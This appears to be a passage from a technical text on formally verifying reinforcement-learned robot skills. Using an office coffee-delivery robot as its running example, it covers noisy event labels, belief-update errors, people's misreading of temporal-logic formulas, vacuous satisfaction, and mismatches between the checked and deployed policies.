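Label errors can also make it impossible to learn a reward machine. If the detector misses the coffee, a real delivery and an empty-handed visit to the office can have the same reported trace, but only the delivery earns a reward. A machine that reads these traces must give both runs the same reward. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives a similar example and shows that no reward machine fits the observed labels and rewards.

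One remedy is to give the policy a probability for each state of the automaton instead of a single current state. After one coffee signal, the robot in the example would assign 0.65 to "has coffee" and 0.35 to "no coffee", and it could learn to visit another coffee machine before going to the office. Prob-IRM, the method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, uses these probabilities and also learns the reward machine from uncertain events. It randomly samples several definite traces from each uncertain one. It then searches for a small reward machine that fits most of the sampled traces, with a penalty for each trace the machine gets wrong.

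Agents trained this way performed about as well as agents with a handwritten reward machine, and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network as memory. But the method assumes the agent always has correct information about when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, for example from a person watching.

Beliefs are easy to update incorrectly. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably distinguish gold from pyrite. Suppose it gives a square a 0.3 probability of containing gold. If it treats each dig there as an independent chance, its belief that it has found gold after k digs is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten. But the square either contains gold or does not, so the probability should stay at 0.3. Agents with this update rule repeatedly dug in the same square. In a cleaning task, agents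 with the same rule often stayed in the foyer while their belief that the kitchen was clean kept rising. For the same reason, twenty silent readings from a blocked camera in the gallery provide no more evidence than one.

Li and colleagues' best method avoids this mistake by training a network to estimate the automaton's state from the whole history, so the network can learn which errors occur together. In all their environments, it did nearly as well as an agent that received the true labels. The method needs training data with the correct automaton states, and each of the three larger environments required 2,000 episodes of such data. The agent must also receive the true rewards during training. Events that are rare in the training data, which may include the most serious failures, remain hard to recognise.

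An error rate measured under normal conditions does not apply if someone interferes with the detector. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers attackers who insert false events or withhold true ones, which lets them influence the reward machine's state and therefore the agent's behaviour.

Robust training gives some protection against disturbed inputs. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues pass a set of possible inputs through the policy network at once and penalise the network if the resulting actions vary too much. They could verify the trained policies for input disturbances up to nine times larger than with standard reinforcement learning. Such training makes the policy's actions less sensitive to small input errors, but it cannot restore a missing d to the trace.

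### Premise 3: the specification matches what people meant

A person usually has to confirm that a formula expresses the intended requirement, and people are not very good at this. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 situations from a simple game of capture the flag, together with an STL specification for one team's moves. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

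On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. They were usually right when the specification guaranteed a win, but usually wrong when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they find a winning plan, when they should be looking for a losing one. Rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference. Participants with more experience of formal methods tended to score higher, but those familiar with formal methods were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

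People also make mistakes with much shorter formulas. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate between LTL and English. A later study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, did the same for LTLf. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Logic | English to formula | Formula to English |
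|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a logic course | LTL | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers with experience of LTL | LTL | 28% | 15% |
| Students in a course on LTLf, two years | LTLf | 21% and 25% | 16% in both years |
| Researchers at a symposium on finite-trace logics | LTLf | 34% | 20% |

These percentages probably overstate how often errors occur in everyday work. The researchers chose many of the questions because they had revealed misunderstandings before, and an engineer would normally have software to test a formula. But the results show that expertise alone does not prevent errors.

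The most common mistake in writing LTL was to leave out "always". For the office robot, this would give F(c ∧ X F o) ∧ ¬d, which forbids breakage only at the first step. Suppose the robot reaches the kitchen through the passage but returns through the gallery. Its trace is ∅, {c}, {d}, ∅, {o}, and this trace satisfies the faulty formula. A model checker would correctly report that a skill that always behaves this way satisfies the formula with probability 1.

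About half of the students in one group also misread "until". They thought a robot could satisfy ¬d U o by breaking nothing and never reaching the office, although the formula requires it to arrive. A reviewer who makes this mistake cannot tell which parts of a specification the robot can satisfy by standing still.

### Satisfying the letter of the specification

A skill can satisfy a formula for the wrong reason, even when the formula's author understands it. The formula G(c → F o) means "whenever the robot collects coffee, it later reaches the office". A robot that never collects coffee satisfies it trivially, or vacuously. A high satisfaction probability can hide the same problem. If the robot collects coffee in only 1% of runs and then reaches the office in half of those, it satisfies the formula with probability 0.995.

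A vacuity check replaces part of the formula with something stricter and tests whether the skill still passes. Here the engineer can replace F o with "false", which turns the formula into G ¬c, "the robot never collects coffee". If the skill satisfies this too, the requirement to reach the office did not affect the result. For a skill that involves chance, the engineer can also compute the probability of reaching the office given that the robot has collected coffee. In the example above, this is 0.5, so the skill is faulty even though it satisfies the original formula with probability 0.995. VASO's consistency test can also pass conflicting rules because they can be satisfied vacuously.

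A skill can also satisfy its specification without doing what people wanted. The event o means only that the robot is at the office. A robot could collect a cup, enter the office for one step and leave with the cup still in its gripper. Its trace would count as a clean delivery, and a vacuity check would find nothing wrong, since the robot did collect coffee and reach the office. Somebody has to notice that the specification needs another event, such as "cup on the desk".

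Example traces can help people notice such gaps, but it matters who chooses the examples. In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with 55 people, who could answer only "valid" or "invalid". Some groups had to draw three winning paths before approving a specification, or one losing path before rejecting it. In one of these groups, software checked that each path obeyed the specification.

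| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Paths required | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Paths required and checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and guessing would give 50%. When nobody checked the paths, 34% of them violated the specification they were supposed to illustrate. Even correct examples could mislead, because drawing three winning paths does not show that there is no losing one. When a specification was faulty, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that obeyed it.

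Hurley and colleagues suggest that software should find the edge cases instead. For the faulty office formula, it could show people the trace ∅, {c}, {d}, ∅, {o}, and most would immediately see that the robot had broken something. Roy and Huang's distinguishing questions work similarly. Neither study of STL tested this kind of help.

Other tools help people write formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which computes a formula's meaning and generates example behaviours, so that users can compare these with what they intended and revise the formula. The researchers found it useful for their own formulas even though they had a background in logic, but this was not a controlled test.

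*Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) reports that people answered questions about specifications more accurately and quickly when the formulas had several levels, averaging 47.1 seconds per question instead of 78.3. But the two versions of each specification were not logically equivalent, and the analysis excluded people with low scores. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) use known misconceptions for teaching, such as the belief that in "x until y", x must become false when y becomes true.

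A second person can also review the specification, preferably by trying to find a bad run that it accepts. Asking only whether the formula looks right risks the bias towards approval that Siu and colleagues found.

### Premise 4: the checked policy is the policy that runs

A proof applies to one exact policy, but engineers often change a policy between checking it and using it. For example, they may store the network's weights with fewer digits so that it runs faster on the robot's small computer. Suppose the network gives the passage a score of 2.04 and the gallery 2.01, so the robot takes the passage. If rounding changes both scores to 2.0, a program that breaks ties alphabetically will choose the gallery instead.

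Further training can also invalidate the result of a check. If the office robot keeps learning after the check and starts choosing the kitchen with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6, the probability of a clean delivery falls from 0.919 to 0.884, even if the building stays the same. The skill then no longer meets a 90% requirement.

Memory is easier to overlook. Suppose an engineer checks an office skill whose memory starts at "no coffee", but nobody resets it between real deliveries. After the first delivery, the memory still contains "has coffee", so the robot begins the second by going straight to the office without any. The proof is correct, but it covers only deliveries that start with "no coffee" in memory, as the first one did.

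The remedy is to check the policy as it will run, with the rounded network, the same tie-breaking rule, any filter on its actions, and every memory state in which a run can start. The engineer can record a digital fingerprint of all the files involved, so that any later change shows up and triggers a new check. Checking a small model this way takes little compute.

Gross tests how sensitive the result is to coarser inputs by replacing the exact values of one input with a few representative ones, rebuilding the Markov chain and recomputing the probability. If the probability hardly changes, the policy does not depend on precise values of that input. The test changes the policy's inputs but leaves its computation the same, so it is no substitute for checking a network with rounded weights.

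### Whether the checks are worth their cost

Testing the robot instead of proving its skill correct relies on nearly the same premises. Judging whether each run succeeded requires correct observations and a suitable definition of success. The robot that people use must also be the one that the engineer tested. Testing in the real building avoids the need for a model but assumes that future conditions will resemble those of the test. An informal success rate still depends on these assumptions, even though nobody has to write them down to report it.

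A formal check forces people to state their assumptions. Manganaris and colleagues note that making a system behave "as desired" is a highly ambiguous aim, and that choosing a formal model is the first step in removing the ambiguity. People can then measure whether the model's 5% chance of straying is accurate, or object that the labelling function's definition of "at the office" does not include handing over the cup.

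A formula's precise meaning mainly helps software, which can search for violations that a human reader would miss. The common claim that formulas are easy for people to understand is separate. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers that made such claims about temporal logic, and none had tested them on people other than the researchers.

Counterexamples are useful even when the model is inaccurate. If a model checker finds a sequence of moves that leads the robot into the gallery, the engineer can try to reproduce it on the real robot with the decorations removed. If the robot does enter the gallery, the fault is real, whereas one run cannot confirm a proof of safety. Formal checks on a rough model can therefore be useful for finding faults, even if nobody should rely on the probabilities they produce.

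An engineer can also use one specification for training, model checking and monitoring, and keep using it when the policy changes. But reuse can carry the same mistake into all three. If they all rely on the camera that cannot see one of the decorations, the training reward, the proof and the monitor will all miss damage to that decoration. To find this error, the engineer needs evidence from another source, such as a person who walks through the gallery after a sample of runs.

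An engineer can also use the four premises to see where more work would help. For the office robot, 200 observed trips leave a range from 0.86 to 0.96, so the engineer would learn more by watching another thousand trips than by computing 0.919 to more decimal places.
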